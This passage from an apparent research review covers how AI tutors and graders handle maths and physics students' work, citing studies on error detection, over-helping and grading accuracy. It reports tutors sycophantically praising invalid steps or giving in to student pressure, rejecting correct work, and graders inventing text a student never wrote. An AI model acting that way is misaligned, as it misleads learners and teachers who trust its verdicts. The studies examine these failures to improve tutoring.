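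In one example, the proof contained the statement "It is not the case that both G is false and B is true." The simulated student concluded that G and B are both true. This doesn't follow, because the statement also holds if G is true and B is false. One tutor replied, "Great job applying double negation here!" Another tutor, which had the expert solution, suggested a different rule but did not say that the student's step was invalid.

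Giving the tutor more of the expert solution barely changed its judgments. Tutors with the full solution identified errors more precisely, but they often steered students who had valid alternative solutions back toward the expert one.

These rates may be too pessimistic for current tutors. Several of the models are old, and the number of judgments implies that each model judged steps it had written itself. Real students' errors might be easier for a model to catch than its own.

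Other systems also reject valid work. The GPT-4o tutor for physics olympiad entrants rejected one student's valid choice of axes. In the Munich statistics exam, some questions supplied an intermediate value for students who hadn't solved the previous part. Herklotz and colleagues found several cases in which GPT-4 ignored this option and treated an answer that used the supplied value as wrong.

Formal proof checkers, which accept only steps they can verify, don't completely solve the problem of finding students' mistakes. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system built on the proof checker Lean marked textbook facts as unverified if they weren't in its small library, which misled students into thinking the facts were wrong.

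AI tutors may be more likely to call a student's reply incorrect when they see more of the conversation. When Lee and colleagues gave their small models the whole dialogue instead of only the student's last reply, the models called 80% of replies incorrect on average, up from 56%. They recognized 20% of the correct replies, down from 44%.

### When the student pushes back

In a conversation, an AI tutor that first judged a student's work correctly may change its verdict when the student argues. This sycophancy differs from ignorance because the tutor withdraws a correction it was able to make.

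Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, built a test around 360 misconceptions in six subjects, including mathematics and physics. A simulated student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor replies again. The researchers used three kinds of pressure:

- The student appeals to an advanced or unusual setting. For example, a student who believes that (a + b)² = a² + b² might point out that this holds in arithmetic modulo 2, where 2ab counts as zero.
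- The student appeals to authority, for example by insisting that the class notes contain the claim.
- The student shows distress, for example by begging the tutor not to make them feel stupid.

The tutors, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had instructions to be kind but not to validate incorrect claims. Each still gave way in about 14% of the test conversations:

| Pressure | GPT-5.2: all subjects | Math | Physics | Claude Sonnet 4.5: all subjects | Math | Physics |
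|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual setting | 8% | 12% | 6% | 18% | 26% | 12% |
| Authority | 17% | 13% | 22% | 15% | 10% | 18% |
| Distress | 18% | 15% | 18% | 9% | 6% | 3% |

The totals are similar, but the models have different weaknesses. GPT-5.2 gave in more often to authority and distress, while Claude was most easily led into an unusual setting, especially in mathematics. This happened more often when the student had sounded unsure at the start (27%) than confident (14%), so deference to confident people doesn't fully explain the problem.

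It is hard to judge whether a tutor has given in, because a kind correction can be worded much like a polite concession. GPT-5.2 and Claude also served as judges, and GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies. The researchers settled all 530 disagreements between the judges themselves and found sycophancy in 520. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found sycophancy in 10. If that share held for all such replies, the overall rate would be about 23% instead of 14%. The test scored only the reply after the pressure, so it doesn't show how often the tutor would have endorsed the misconception without pressure.

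Kasneci and Kasneci call such failures a safety risk because students trust a tutor and rarely check it, so a false belief may last. They discuss the objection that these failures are a matter of teaching quality and that calling them a safety issue stretches the term. Another objection is that tutors should sometimes defer to a teacher, for instance by accepting the convention in a student's notes that zero is a natural number. A third is that blunt correction can discourage students. They reply that they count only cases where the tutor endorses or blurs a claim it should correct, and that a tutor can be gentle without doing either. This answers the objections about conventions and tact. The word "safety" matters less than whether students go on to believe the error, which the study did not measure.

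Some evidence suggests that users don't notice when a model yields to their mistaken views. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices used chatbots to debug machine-learning programs. A highly sycophantic chatbot reinforced their misconceptions and led them to rely on it too much, and they did poorly. Most participants did not notice the sycophancy.

A student can influence a model's answer just by mentioning one. In *Check My Work?* (2025), GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, answered 68% of questions correctly when the student made no suggestion. Its accuracy rose by about 15 points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when the student mentioned a wrong one. Larger models changed less. When a small model like this agrees with a student's answer, its agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if it had reached the same answer without a hint.

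Pressure from a student can also make a tutor reject correct work. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models on trusses, frames of straight bars like those in many bridges. Students work out the force in each bar and whether the bar is stretched or compressed. In one test, the student presents a correct solution but insists that it is wrong, saying that friends, the professor and the textbook's answer key all disagree with it.

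Gemini 4 Argon rejected the student's correct work on only 1.6% of the problems it had solved itself, while GLM-5.3-Flash did so on 50%. Skill at solving problems didn't reliably predict whether a model would accept correct work. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed the student's correct work on only 78%, whereas GPT-6 Astra scored about 97% on both. In a classroom, a disagreeing answer key would be real evidence and might lead a good tutor to check again, but nearly all the failures were flat statements that the work was wrong, even though the models had the full problem and solution. The test didn't include a neutral question about the same correct work, so some models may simply be too ready to find fault.

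When the student's work contained an error and the student asked neutrally whether it was correct, every model found the faulty step in at least 90% of cases. The conditions were easy, though, because the work was typed in numbered steps with clear diagrams and had at most one error. Errors were always in the first step in one set of problems and nearly always in the second step in the other. Real students skip steps, mix notations and make several mistakes at once.

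A tutor that never changed its verdict would resist pressure from students, but it would also reject correct objections. The tutor can infer little about who is right from how an objection is worded. It can handle both correct and mistaken objections by rechecking the disputed step and asking the student to justify it. Students may also press for the solution itself, and the tutor then has to decide how much help to give.

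### Sorting written explanations in physics

LLMs have come close to human graders on the more limited task of judging whether a student's answer and explanation are correct. In *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions*, Savage and Rebello (2025) had about 1,130 university students write answers to three questions on energy and momentum. GPT-4o graded the responses, and one human graded a random sample of 231. GPT-4o marked 33%, 27% and 45% of the responses fully correct on the three questions, and the human marked 34%, 30% and 45%.

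Totals can match even when individual verdicts differ. Savage and Rebello therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The kappa for agreement between the AI and the human grader was 0.74, 0.65 and 0.89 on the three questions. On the second question, two graders who marked 27% and 30% of responses correct at random would agree about 59% of the time, so a kappa of 0.65 implies agreement on about 86% of responses. A lecturer could use grading this accurate to see what a class has understood, but a tutor with the same error rate would misjudge about one student in seven on that question, if the human grader was right. Assigning marks raises further problems, such as partial credit.

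GPT-4o also caught some right answers that students reached by wrong reasoning. One student correctly wrote that a steel block moves faster after a bullet bounces off it than a wooden block does after a bullet lodges in it. But the student wrongly thought that momentum isn't conserved in the collision with the wood. A multiple-choice test would have counted the answer as correct.

The task was easier than tutoring. The course had taught students to state a claim and support it with evidence and reasoning, so GPT-4o had much more information than Eedi's 16 words provided. It handled only three questions, had to give only a verdict and a broad category, and didn't have to answer students' objections.

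The categories are also less certain than the verdicts, because the human grader checked only the verdicts. One student wrote that the solution needs both the energy and the momentum principle, but GPT-4o labeled the response "Omission of Energy Conservation", with the explanation that the student hadn't said how to apply the principle. A tutor that relied on this label might remind the student to consider energy, which the student had already done.

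## How much help the tutor gives

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example to show how a correct reply can do harm. A student working on 3x + 5 = 20 asks, "Is x = 2?" If the tutor replies that x is 5 and shows the subtraction and division that lead to it, the student has nothing left to practice. The tutor could instead ask the student to put 2 back into the equation. The left side comes to 11, so the student sees that 2 is too small and still has the equation to solve.

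But if the tutor just asks for a check, a student who guessed 2 because they don't know how to deal with the + 5 learns only that the guess was wrong, and may go on guessing. Education researchers call the problem of how much help to give the assistance dilemma, because too much help removes the effort that produces learning and too little leaves the student stuck.

### How often tutors help too much

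SafeTutors tests how AI tutors respond when students look for shortcuts in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It contains 3,135 single exchanges and 2,820 longer dialogues, and it divides harm to learning into 11 dimensions with 48 more specific risks. Three LLM judges vote on whether each response is harmful. In the single exchanges, models gave away the answer in roughly 14% to 38% of replies, depending on the model and subject.

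Hazra and colleagues report that "pedagogical failures" rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in dialogues. These figures cover only one of the study's 11 dimensions, the relationship between student and tutor. A tutor fails on this dimension if it encourages students to trust it too much, leave decisions to it or become emotionally attached to it. Averaged over all the dimensions, harm rose by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the subject. The rate of false or misleading information fell from 60.5% to 11.9%, perhaps because the dialogues gave the models more context or used different student messages.

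The test's design also raises the rates. The researchers generated student messages meant to provoke a particular failure and had GPT-5.2 filter out those that did not seem risky enough. The dialogues escalate over five to eight messages, a technique borrowed from research on getting chatbots to break their rules. In one, the student has to find the price of 15 brown socks, given that two white socks cost 45 cents, 25 cents more than one brown sock. The student asks for an explanation, then for the steps, then says they are stuck, and then writes, "Just tell me the answer, please." By that point a good human tutor might well work through the problem. The test therefore shows how models behave under pressure but gives little indication of how often ordinary sessions go wrong.

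The definition of harm is also broad. A tutor can fail by confirming a correct answer without first asking the student to judge it, or by explaining something so smoothly that the student may overestimate their understanding. This breadth helps explain why the open models' harm rates were mostly between 60% and 90% on many dimensions, although they gave away answers much less often.

Ten of the 11 models were open models from 2024 or earlier, with at most 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The other, GPT-5-mini, is newer but did better than the rest only in single exchanges. In mathematics, its average harm rate across the 11 dimensions rose from 34% in single exchanges to 76% in dialogues, a much larger rise than the average model's, so a model that responds well to one request for a shortcut may still give in by the fourth.

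SafeTutors can't show whether a tutor helps too much without being pushed to. Zhang, Ross and colleagues tested this in *When Help is Unhelpful*, using a method called TutorMoments. They collected transcripts of real online math tutoring for American children in grades 2 to 7. Experienced math teachers marked moments where the student needed more support, and others where the student was ready for a challenge, such as explaining a correct answer or trying a harder problem. AI models then took over from the human tutor at 520 of these moments, half of each kind, and wrote three replies to a simulated student.

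Each model worked with two sets of instructions. The plain version told it to use everything it knew about great tutoring. The detailed version explained the trade-off and told it to support students when the content was hard for them and challenge them once they had mastered the basics. Claude Opus 4.8 scored all the replies, including its own, and a tutor that made the task easier than necessary failed whatever the moment called for:

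| Tutor | Supported students who needed it | Challenged students who were ready | Avoided excessive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, plain | 27% | 5% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 77% | 53% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain | 73% | 22% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed | 90% | 71% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain | 62% | 21% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, detailed | 86% | 83% | 90% |
| Human tutors | 46% | 18% | 50% |

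The table doesn't show that the models tutor better than people. The teachers looked partly for moments where the human tutor had missed an opportunity, which lowers the human scores. The detailed instructions also describe what earns a high score, so they were likely to improve the models' scores somewhat. Claude Opus 4.8's scores may be too high, because models can favor their own output.

Higher scores also don't prove that a tutor adapts to the student. The scoring doesn't penalize challenging a student who needs support, so a tutor that asked every student to explain their reasoning could score well both when students need support and when they are ready for a challenge. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured how much each tutor's mix of actions differed between these two situations. For Claude Opus 4.8, the difference was almost the same with both sets of instructions. Its higher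 scores may mean that it demanded more of all students without getting better at telling which ones were ready for a challenge.

With plain instructions, the seven models challenged students appropriately in only 2% to 22% of the moments that called for it. Scoring errors may explain part of this, since the scoring model missed about 45% of the challenges that teachers had noted in the human tutors' lessons. But even if GPT-5.5's true rate were twice its measured 5%, it would still be low. Instructions seem to make a large difference, and a student who just types "be my tutor" will probably get too much help.

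### Whether questions teach more than explanations

Both of these tests measure the quality of the tutor's replies, so they can't show whether students learn more when the tutor holds back the answer. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) tested this in *Turning Errors into Successes* with 400 American adults who had failed to write an equation for a fencing problem. In that problem, 200 feet of fencing encloses a rectangle with a river along one side, so a correct equation is x + 2y = 200. The participants then practiced three related problems, one where the fence had a gate, one where it had internal dividers and one where its materials had different prices.

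After each attempt, participants received one of four kinds of feedback, chosen at random for each person:

- The correct equation alone.
- The correct equation with a diagram and an explanation prepared in advance.
- The same material and, after an error, two or three sentences from Gemini 3.5 Flash about that particular error.
- A conversation in which Gemini asked questions to guide the participant to the correct equation. If the participant hadn't found it after six replies, Gemini gave it.

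One conversation was about a yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate in one of the sides of length x. The participant had written x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked for the perimeter without a gate, and the participant gave 2x + 2y. The tutor then asked how the gate changed the amount of fencing. The participant said they had removed one x because that side wasn't needed, which showed that they had treated the gate as a whole side. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the whole side, and the participant arrived at 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

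Everyone took a test right after practicing. Three of its questions were harder versions of the practice problems, one involved a missing side like the river problem, and one combined several features:

| Feedback | Practiced types | Missing side | Combined features | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 |
| Generic explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 |
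| Personalized explanation | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 |
| Socratic tutoring | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 |

On the practiced question types, the Socratic group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) above the average of the two explanation groups. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), meaning that chance alone would produce one at least this large about one time in 20. The groups did not differ reliably on the other two question types.

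The main reason for caution is that Socratic tutoring took six minutes longer. The explanation groups spent a little over two minutes on each problem, so they could have practiced two or three more in that time. Nobody knows whether that would have taught them as much. The conversations also differed from the explanations in several ways at once, because people had to try again, were given the problem in parts and received encouragement. Software without an LLM could do some of this, for example by requiring a right answer before moving on.

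Participants corrected 64% of their errors during the conversations. Despite the extra work, they found the session less frustrating than the explanation groups did.

There was no evidence that personalized explanations taught more than generic ones. They were added to the generic explanation, so they may have given people more to read but little new information. The explanations also didn't reliably teach more than the correct answer alone, although people who received explanations or Socratic tutoring rated their feedback as more helpful.

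### Help after a mistake

Asher and colleagues' tutor stepped in after every error and kept participants on the problem. Most tutors wait for students to ask for help, and in a long trial of Khanmigo, students seldom used it, even after making mistakes. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested a more active tutor in ordinary classes. More than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 in Tennessee used a practice platform called NUMI for one class period and took a short test about a week later.

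The researchers randomly gave half the students an AI tutor. After a first mistake, the tutor took the student through the solution step by step. It could also offer a hint before the student answered, by giving a choice between two possible first steps. Students without the tutor saw a worked solution after each mistake. Separately, the researchers randomly assigned half of all students to a mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row before moving on. Under this rule, a student who gets an answer from the tutor still has to solve the next problems.

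Among students without AI, the rule added 4.6 questions to the first exercise and raised the share who reached three correct answers in a row by 29 percentage points, but their scores a week later were no better. This may be because a short run of correct answers is weak evidence of mastery. A student with a 50% chance of getting each question right has about a 51% chance of getting at least three in a row somewhere in ten questions.

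Among students under the mastery rule, those with AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to answer the next question correctly after a mistake. They needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer, but took almost three minutes longer. These comparisons are less reliable than the experiment's other results, because the AI also changed which students made mistakes and when.

A week later, 40.2% of the students who had both the AI and the rule correctly answered the question on the first exercise they had practiced, compared with 37.0% of those who had only the rule. This difference is small and could be due to chance (p = 0.065), but practice itself had an effect of similar size. Among students with neither the AI nor the rule, the share of correct answers was only about 4 percentage points higher on the first exercise they had practiced than on the equivalent one they hadn't.

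The AI made no clear difference for students without the mastery rule or on topics that students hadn't practiced. It also produced no clear gain on the harder second exercise. FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* describes this as a limit to the benefits, but students also had less time for that exercise because the AI had slowed them down. Oreopoulos told the reporters that the study offers "at least some hints that it has some positive value" compared with no AI.

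A tutor can also require students to make an attempt before it helps. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, gave students in a university discrete mathematics course two tools for writing proofs. The first was a reviewer that had the correct solution and highlighted the faulty passages in a proof that students pasted in, but students couldn't converse with it. The second was a chatbot instructed to guide students with questions, though those who kept insisting could get the answer.

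The experiment tested the two tools together, giving both to half of the 148 students after the first midterm exam and to the rest after the second. Between the midterms, students with the tools averaged 99.6% on homework, compared with 96.6% for those without. The two groups did not differ significantly on the second midterm, the only exam they took when just one group had received the tools. The homework gain may therefore mean only that students fixed their proofs before handing them in.

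Chen and colleagues' comparison of the reviewer with the chatbot is only correlational, because students chose how much to use each one. Students who used the chatbot more before the third midterm scored lower on it, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier exam scores, homework and confidence. Reviewer use was not significantly linked to scores on that midterm. Before the final exam, less confident students used the reviewer more, and greater use of it was associated with higher scores. The negative association between chatbot use and scores was no longer significant.

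As with the PISA data, struggling students may have turned to the chatbot more often, and earlier scores wouldn't reflect difficulties that began with new material. Chen and colleagues say they can't tell whether heavy chatbot use causes students' low confidence or results from it.

### Students who bypass the questions

Guiding questions can't help students who ignore them. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to score how far students followed the tutor's lead in 9,490 chats from nine collections. The scale runs from −1, for a student who always chooses their own direction, to +1, for one who always takes up the tutor's questions and suggestions.

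In four collections of chats that researchers use to build or test AI tutors, average scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. Most of these chats involve a simulated student. Real university students used two chatbots that were instructed to guide them, and these averaged 0.30 and 0.36. Khan Academy's chats averaged 0.68, but they were selected as examples of effective use. Two chatbots without teaching instructions averaged about zero.

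More guidance did not reliably lead students to follow it. Across the three guiding chatbots, the correlation between the amount of guidance and the student's response was 0.35, so guidance accounts for only about 12% of the variation in how students ranked (0.35² ≈ 0.12). The student's goal, deadline and earlier effort probably matter as well. A chatbot is also easier to ignore than a human tutor, whose questions a student might feel rude ignoring.

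Some students who bypassed the tutor were learning in their own way. In one chat, the tutor asked for the quadratic formula, and the student asked whether the "a*c method", a way of factoring, would work instead. For 2x² + 7x + 3 = 0, this method involves multiplying 2 by 3, finding two numbers with a product of 6 and a sum of 7, and using them to reach (2x + 1)(x + 3) = 0. The student's message scored −0.5, although a teacher would probably welcome the question. In another chat on Neagu and colleagues' poster, a student who had received a full solution replied with their own working, perhaps to check it, and the reply scored −1.

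Research on how students seek help distinguishes asking for just enough help to continue from asking someone else to do the task. The same message, "give me the answer", can come from a student avoiding the work or from one who has tried for hours and needs to see a worked solution, and someone reading the chat log often can't tell which. Neagu and colleagues therefore argue that bypassing isn't necessarily harmful, but they had no data on learning to test this. Human raters agreed with about 79% of the scores they checked, and several of the collections cover writing or programming instead of mathematics.

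This affects how researchers should test tutors. Zhang and colleagues point out that one test, MathTutorBench, favors replies that guide the student over those that give the answer, and that another, MRBench, penalizes any reply that reveals it. A tutor trained to do well on such tests could keep questioning a student who is lost. Human tutors in the British LearnLM trial sometimes cut the model's questioning short. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that students may lose interest once they realize a tutor won't give answers, which could be why a hints-only tutor in a Turkish trial did not raise exam scores.

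Even teachers find it hard to judge when to give the answer. When several teachers assessed the same moment in Zhang and colleagues' transcripts, they all agreed on whether it called for support only 68% of the time, and on whether it called for a challenge 63% of the time. A fixed limit, such as the six replies in Asher and colleagues' experiment, prevents endless questioning but is the same for every student. The Tennessee mastery rule makes giving the answer too early less harmful, because the student then has to solve new problems. None of these experiments compared giving the answer early with giving it late under a mastery rule.

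## Grading students' written work

A tutor that misunderstands a student's working can ask another question, but a grader has to mark what is on the page. Ordinary software can mark multiple-choice and numerical answers, while LLMs can also mark derivations, proofs and explanations, including handwritten ones.

### From photograph to feedback

Suppose a student has to find the final speed of a block that starts from rest and slides 10 m down a frictionless 30° slope. The acceleration along the slope is g sin 30° = 4.9 m/s², so v = √(2as) = √(2 × 4.9 × 10) ≈ 9.9 m/s. The student instead uses g cos 30° ≈ 8.5 m/s² and gets v = √(2 × 8.5 × 10) ≈ 13.0 m/s.

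An AI grader deals with this page in six steps, though one model may carry out several of them at once:

1. Someone photographs or scans the page. A blurred or cropped image may lose a line of working.
2. The model transcribes the handwriting. It may read an untidy "cos" as the "sin" in the model solution.
3. It matches the working to the rubric, which means finding the evidence for each criterion.
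4. It decides how much partial credit the work deserves.
5. The software adds up the marks. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the total can be right when several of the marks are wrong.
6. The model writes feedback. A useful comment here would ask what g cos θ gives on a level surface. With θ = 0 it gives 9.8 m/s², so a block on a flat table would speed away by itself.

The fourth step depends on how the rubric treats an error carried forward, a mistake that makes later results wrong even though the later steps are sound. Many mark schemes take marks off for such a mistake only once. The student would then earn three marks out of four:

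| Criterion (one mark each) | What the student did | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Uses g sin θ for the acceleration | Used g cos θ | 0 |
| Chooses v = √(2as) | Chose it | 1 |
| Substitutes the acceleration and distance | Substituted 8.5 and 10 | 1 |
| Calculates the speed, with its unit | Got 13.0 m/s, which is right for those values | 1 |

A grader that only compares results with the model solution would withhold the last mark and perhaps the third. To award them, it has to work out the speed for an acceleration of 8.5 m/s², a number that is not in the model solution. Some rubrics give the last mark only for the correct speed, and under those the student earns two marks.

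Graders can disagree widely about how to mark an error that affects later steps. In a handwritten electromagnetism problem that Donaldson and colleagues used, the student wrote 0.16 m for a plate separation of 0.15 m. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a minor slip, carried the error forward and gave 4 marks out of 5. The human marker gave 1, because the wrong value led to errors in both the electric field and the acceleration calculated from it. The researchers note that other human markers might have used different criteria.

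### Measuring agreement between graders

Researchers usually judge an AI grader by comparing its marks with a human's. Let hᵢ be the human's mark for student i and aᵢ the AI's, with N students. The simplest measure is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the difference:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |aᵢ − hᵢ|.

Correlation measures how closely the two sets of marks rise and fall together. With h̄ and ā as the average marks, it is

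r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(hᵢ − h̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²).

The correlation between the AI's marks and a human's runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the two sets of marks, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, which can happen even if the marks differ. For example, if a human gives four students 10, 8, 6 and 4, and the AI gives them 8, 6, 4 and 2, the correlation is 1 although the AI gives each student two marks fewer.

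Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) does penalize this. It is a version of Cohen's kappa for marks on a scale, and it counts large differences more heavily than small ones:

QWK = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)².

Here i and j each stand for one of the k possible marks. Oᵢⱼ is the share of papers that got i from the human and j from the AI, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two graders' marks were unrelated. In the example, the squared difference is 4 for every student. If the AI's marks went to the four students at random, the squared difference would average 14, so QWK is 1 − 4/14 ≈ 0.71.

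These three imaginary AI graders all have the same MAE:

| AI marks (human: 10, 8, 6, 4) | MAE | Correlation | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 6, 4, 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 8, 10, 4, 6 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 2 | Undefined | 0.00 |

A teacher could correct the first set of marks by adding two to each. The second set puts some students in the wrong order, and the third doesn't show who did better. A good report of a grading trial therefore gives at least one measure of how large the errors are, one of how well the AI ranks the students, and the average difference, or bias, which shows whether the AI is too harsh or too generous.

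Donaldson and colleagues' results show the same problem in real data. They had newer models mark physics solutions that GPT-4o had written. ChatGPT-5.1's marks had a correlation of 0.92 with the human marks, but the line that best fitted them, in percent, was

AI mark = 30.7 + 0.69 × human mark.

On this line, a solution worth 20% gets about 44%, and a perfect one gets nearly 100%. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a lower correlation (0.87), but its line was close to the line of equal marks, so it was much less generous to weak solutions.

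### Reading the handwriting

In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) tested three inexpensive models on student work from two university courses in Illinois. In a numerical methods course, groups of students photographed their answers to three questions with a laptop or phone during a lecture. In an introductory dynamics course, students answered two questions in supervised midterm exams and captured their pages with document cameras. Each model transcribed and graded a page in a single step, and the researchers compared its decision on every rubric item with the instructor's.

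Gemini 3 Flash did best, matching the instructors on 96–99% of items in the first course but on only 89% and 93% for the two exam questions. The first exam question had five rubric items, so if errors were independent, 0.89⁵ ≈ 56% of students would have had every item graded correctly. A blurred photograph tends to cause errors on several items at once, which would leave more students with no grading errors.

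The researchers also read the model's output for each disagreement to find its cause. For Gemini 3 Flash, they attributed 87% of the errors to transcription and the rest to misuse of the rubric. The 87% appears to be an average of the shares for the five questions. On the exam questions, where most of the errors occurred, transcription's shares were 71% and 75%, so it probably caused about three-quarters of the model's errors overall.

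Many of these errors came from sideways pages or blurred images, including photographs of tablet screens. Sometimes the model invented text where it couldn't read the page. For one sideways page, it reported a correct final answer that the student had not written. Such inventions partly explain why Gemini 3 Flash wrongly awarded an item about 2.5 times as often as it wrongly refused one. The reference solution in the prompt may make the problem worse, because it gives the model plausible text to substitute for what the student wrote.

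Misuse of the rubric mattered more for GPT-5.1. On one question, a vector and its negative were both acceptable because the problem didn't specify the order of subtraction, but GPT-5.1 sometimes rejected the negative. Models also rejected rounded decimals where the reference solution had exact fractions, and occasionally gave full credit to an answer missing a required part.

Donaldson and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that misreading handwriting was not the main cause of grading errors. Models marked the study's correct handwritten physics solutions with almost no error but were much less accurate on imperfect ones. If reading were the main problem, they should have misgraded the correct solutions too. Models that were better at solving text problems also tended to make smaller grading errors, although the study tested only a few models.

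The difference probably arises because Donaldson and colleagues made their scripts for the study, whereas the Illinois students photographed real work in a hurry. The Illinois rubrics also divided the work into yes-or-no items, which required less judgment. If so, clearer photographs would help an AI grade ordinary classwork, but it would still have difficulty deciding how much credit a flawed solution deserves.

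### Partial credit and the wording of the rubric

*Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments* (Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test. GPT-5.5 graded 10,364 scanned pages by 416 students from three sources: a national theory exam in the Indian Physics Olympiad, the final camp that selects India's team for the international contest, and a university exam in quantum mechanics. The official rubrics already covered partial credit, common errors, alternative methods and errors carried forward. A second examiner had checked the official marks.

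After a first round of grading, the researchers studied the disagreements and rewrote some of the instructions. The new version clarified the rubric for three questions, told the model to work page by page and made it say where it had found the evidence for each mark. GPT-5.5 then graded everything again without access to its earlier marks:

| Result | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the official mark, all question parts | 63% | 70% |
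| Exact match where the official mark was partial credit | 25% | 33% |
| Exact match on experimental parts | 45% | 56% |
| Difference of more than one mark, all question parts | 13% | 7% |
| Official top ten also in the AI's top ten, national exam | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The correlations between total scores were between 0.91 and 0.97 in both rounds, even though the model gave the exact partial credit in only a third of cases and at first missed seven of the ten best students in the national exam.

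In the final camp, both rounds produced the same five-student team as the examiners' grading, though in a different order. This was only one selection, from 26 students, and each total combined five exams, which gave errors many chances to cancel. In the quantum mechanics exam, the second round matched 34 of the 40 course grades, and the other six were off by one step on a nine-grade scale.

One question shows why the wording of the rubric matters. It asked for a diagram of how Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, rotates a state. The original rubric gave one mark for a "correct diagram" and two for a detailed mathematical description. One student sketched a circuit instead, and the AI gave 2 marks out of 3, while the official mark was 0.5. After the researchers split the rubric into five specific items, such as axis labels and the angle of rotation, the AI also gave 0.5. Across the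 class, exact agreement on this question rose from 15% to 45%.

The researchers wrote the new instructions after seeing these same papers, so the improvement may be smaller on a new exam. When the model still made errors, it was usually too generous. It sometimes gave credit to work that merely contained plausible symbols, or gave too much credit for a correct final answer that followed seriously flawed reasoning. Such excess credit can hide a misconception. The model also sometimes applied the rule on carried-forward errors differently from the examiners.

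Sapkota and Murshed (2026) varied the strictness of the grading instructions in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*. Six model configurations each graded about 28 students' answers to seven open-ended questions in discrete mathematics. The strict policy required explicit evidence and complete justification. Sapkota and Murshed found this too harsh and added a liberal policy, which gave credit for valid ideas even if the notation or presentation was imperfect.

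| Model | MAE per question, strict | Liberal | MAE for the total, strict | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.48 | 1.88 | 12.7 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.50 | 2.01 | 12.5 | 8.2 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2.22 | 1.89 | 14.7 | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 2.29 | 1.87 | 16.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.52 | 2.02 | 16.3 | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.49 | 2.11 | 18.4 | 13.8 |

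The liberal policy reduced the error for every model. Even so, an error of 8 marks is large, because the students' human-graded totals spanned only about 30 marks. No model exactly matched the human mark for a question more than 22% of the time on average.

The table also shows how errors on individual questions affected the totals. Under the strict policy, ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking's errors averaged 2.29 marks over seven questions, which could add up to at most about 16 marks. Its totals were off by 16.0, so nearly all its errors must have gone in the same direction. Under the liberal policy, ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same error per question, but Gemini's total was off by less because more of its errors canceled out.

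A more lenient grading policy didn't reliably bring the models' ranking of students closer to the human ranking. The correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and rose from 0.01 to 0.20 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 28 students, changes of this size could easily be due to chance. There was only one set of human marks, so some of the disagreement may also come from inconsistent human grading.

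These results look much worse than those from the physics olympiad, although the models were of a similar generation. The olympiad had unusually detailed rubrics, and its marks had gone through a second check. The two studies also differ in subject, students and number of exams, so they can't show how much of the gap is due to the rubrics.

### Different tasks and the limits of human markers

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, compared AI grading of physics questions, essays and scientific plots. The graders were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1, but only the first three could mark plots. The researchers measured how well the models ordered students' work using Spearman correlation, which applies the correlation formula to students' ranks instead of their marks.

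| Task | Spearman correlation of AI and human marks | AI's mean absolute error | Human markers' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| School and textbook questions, with the solution | 0.82–0.89 | 7–11% of the marks | 5% |
| University exam questions, without the solution | 0.61–0.69 | 20–25% of the marks | Not measured |
| Plots from programming exercises | 0.84–0.91 | 4.2–7.1 marks out of 70 | 2.4–5.2 |
| Essays, with a guide and marked examples | −0.02 to 0.11 | 3.0–5.9 marks out of 100 | 6.8 |

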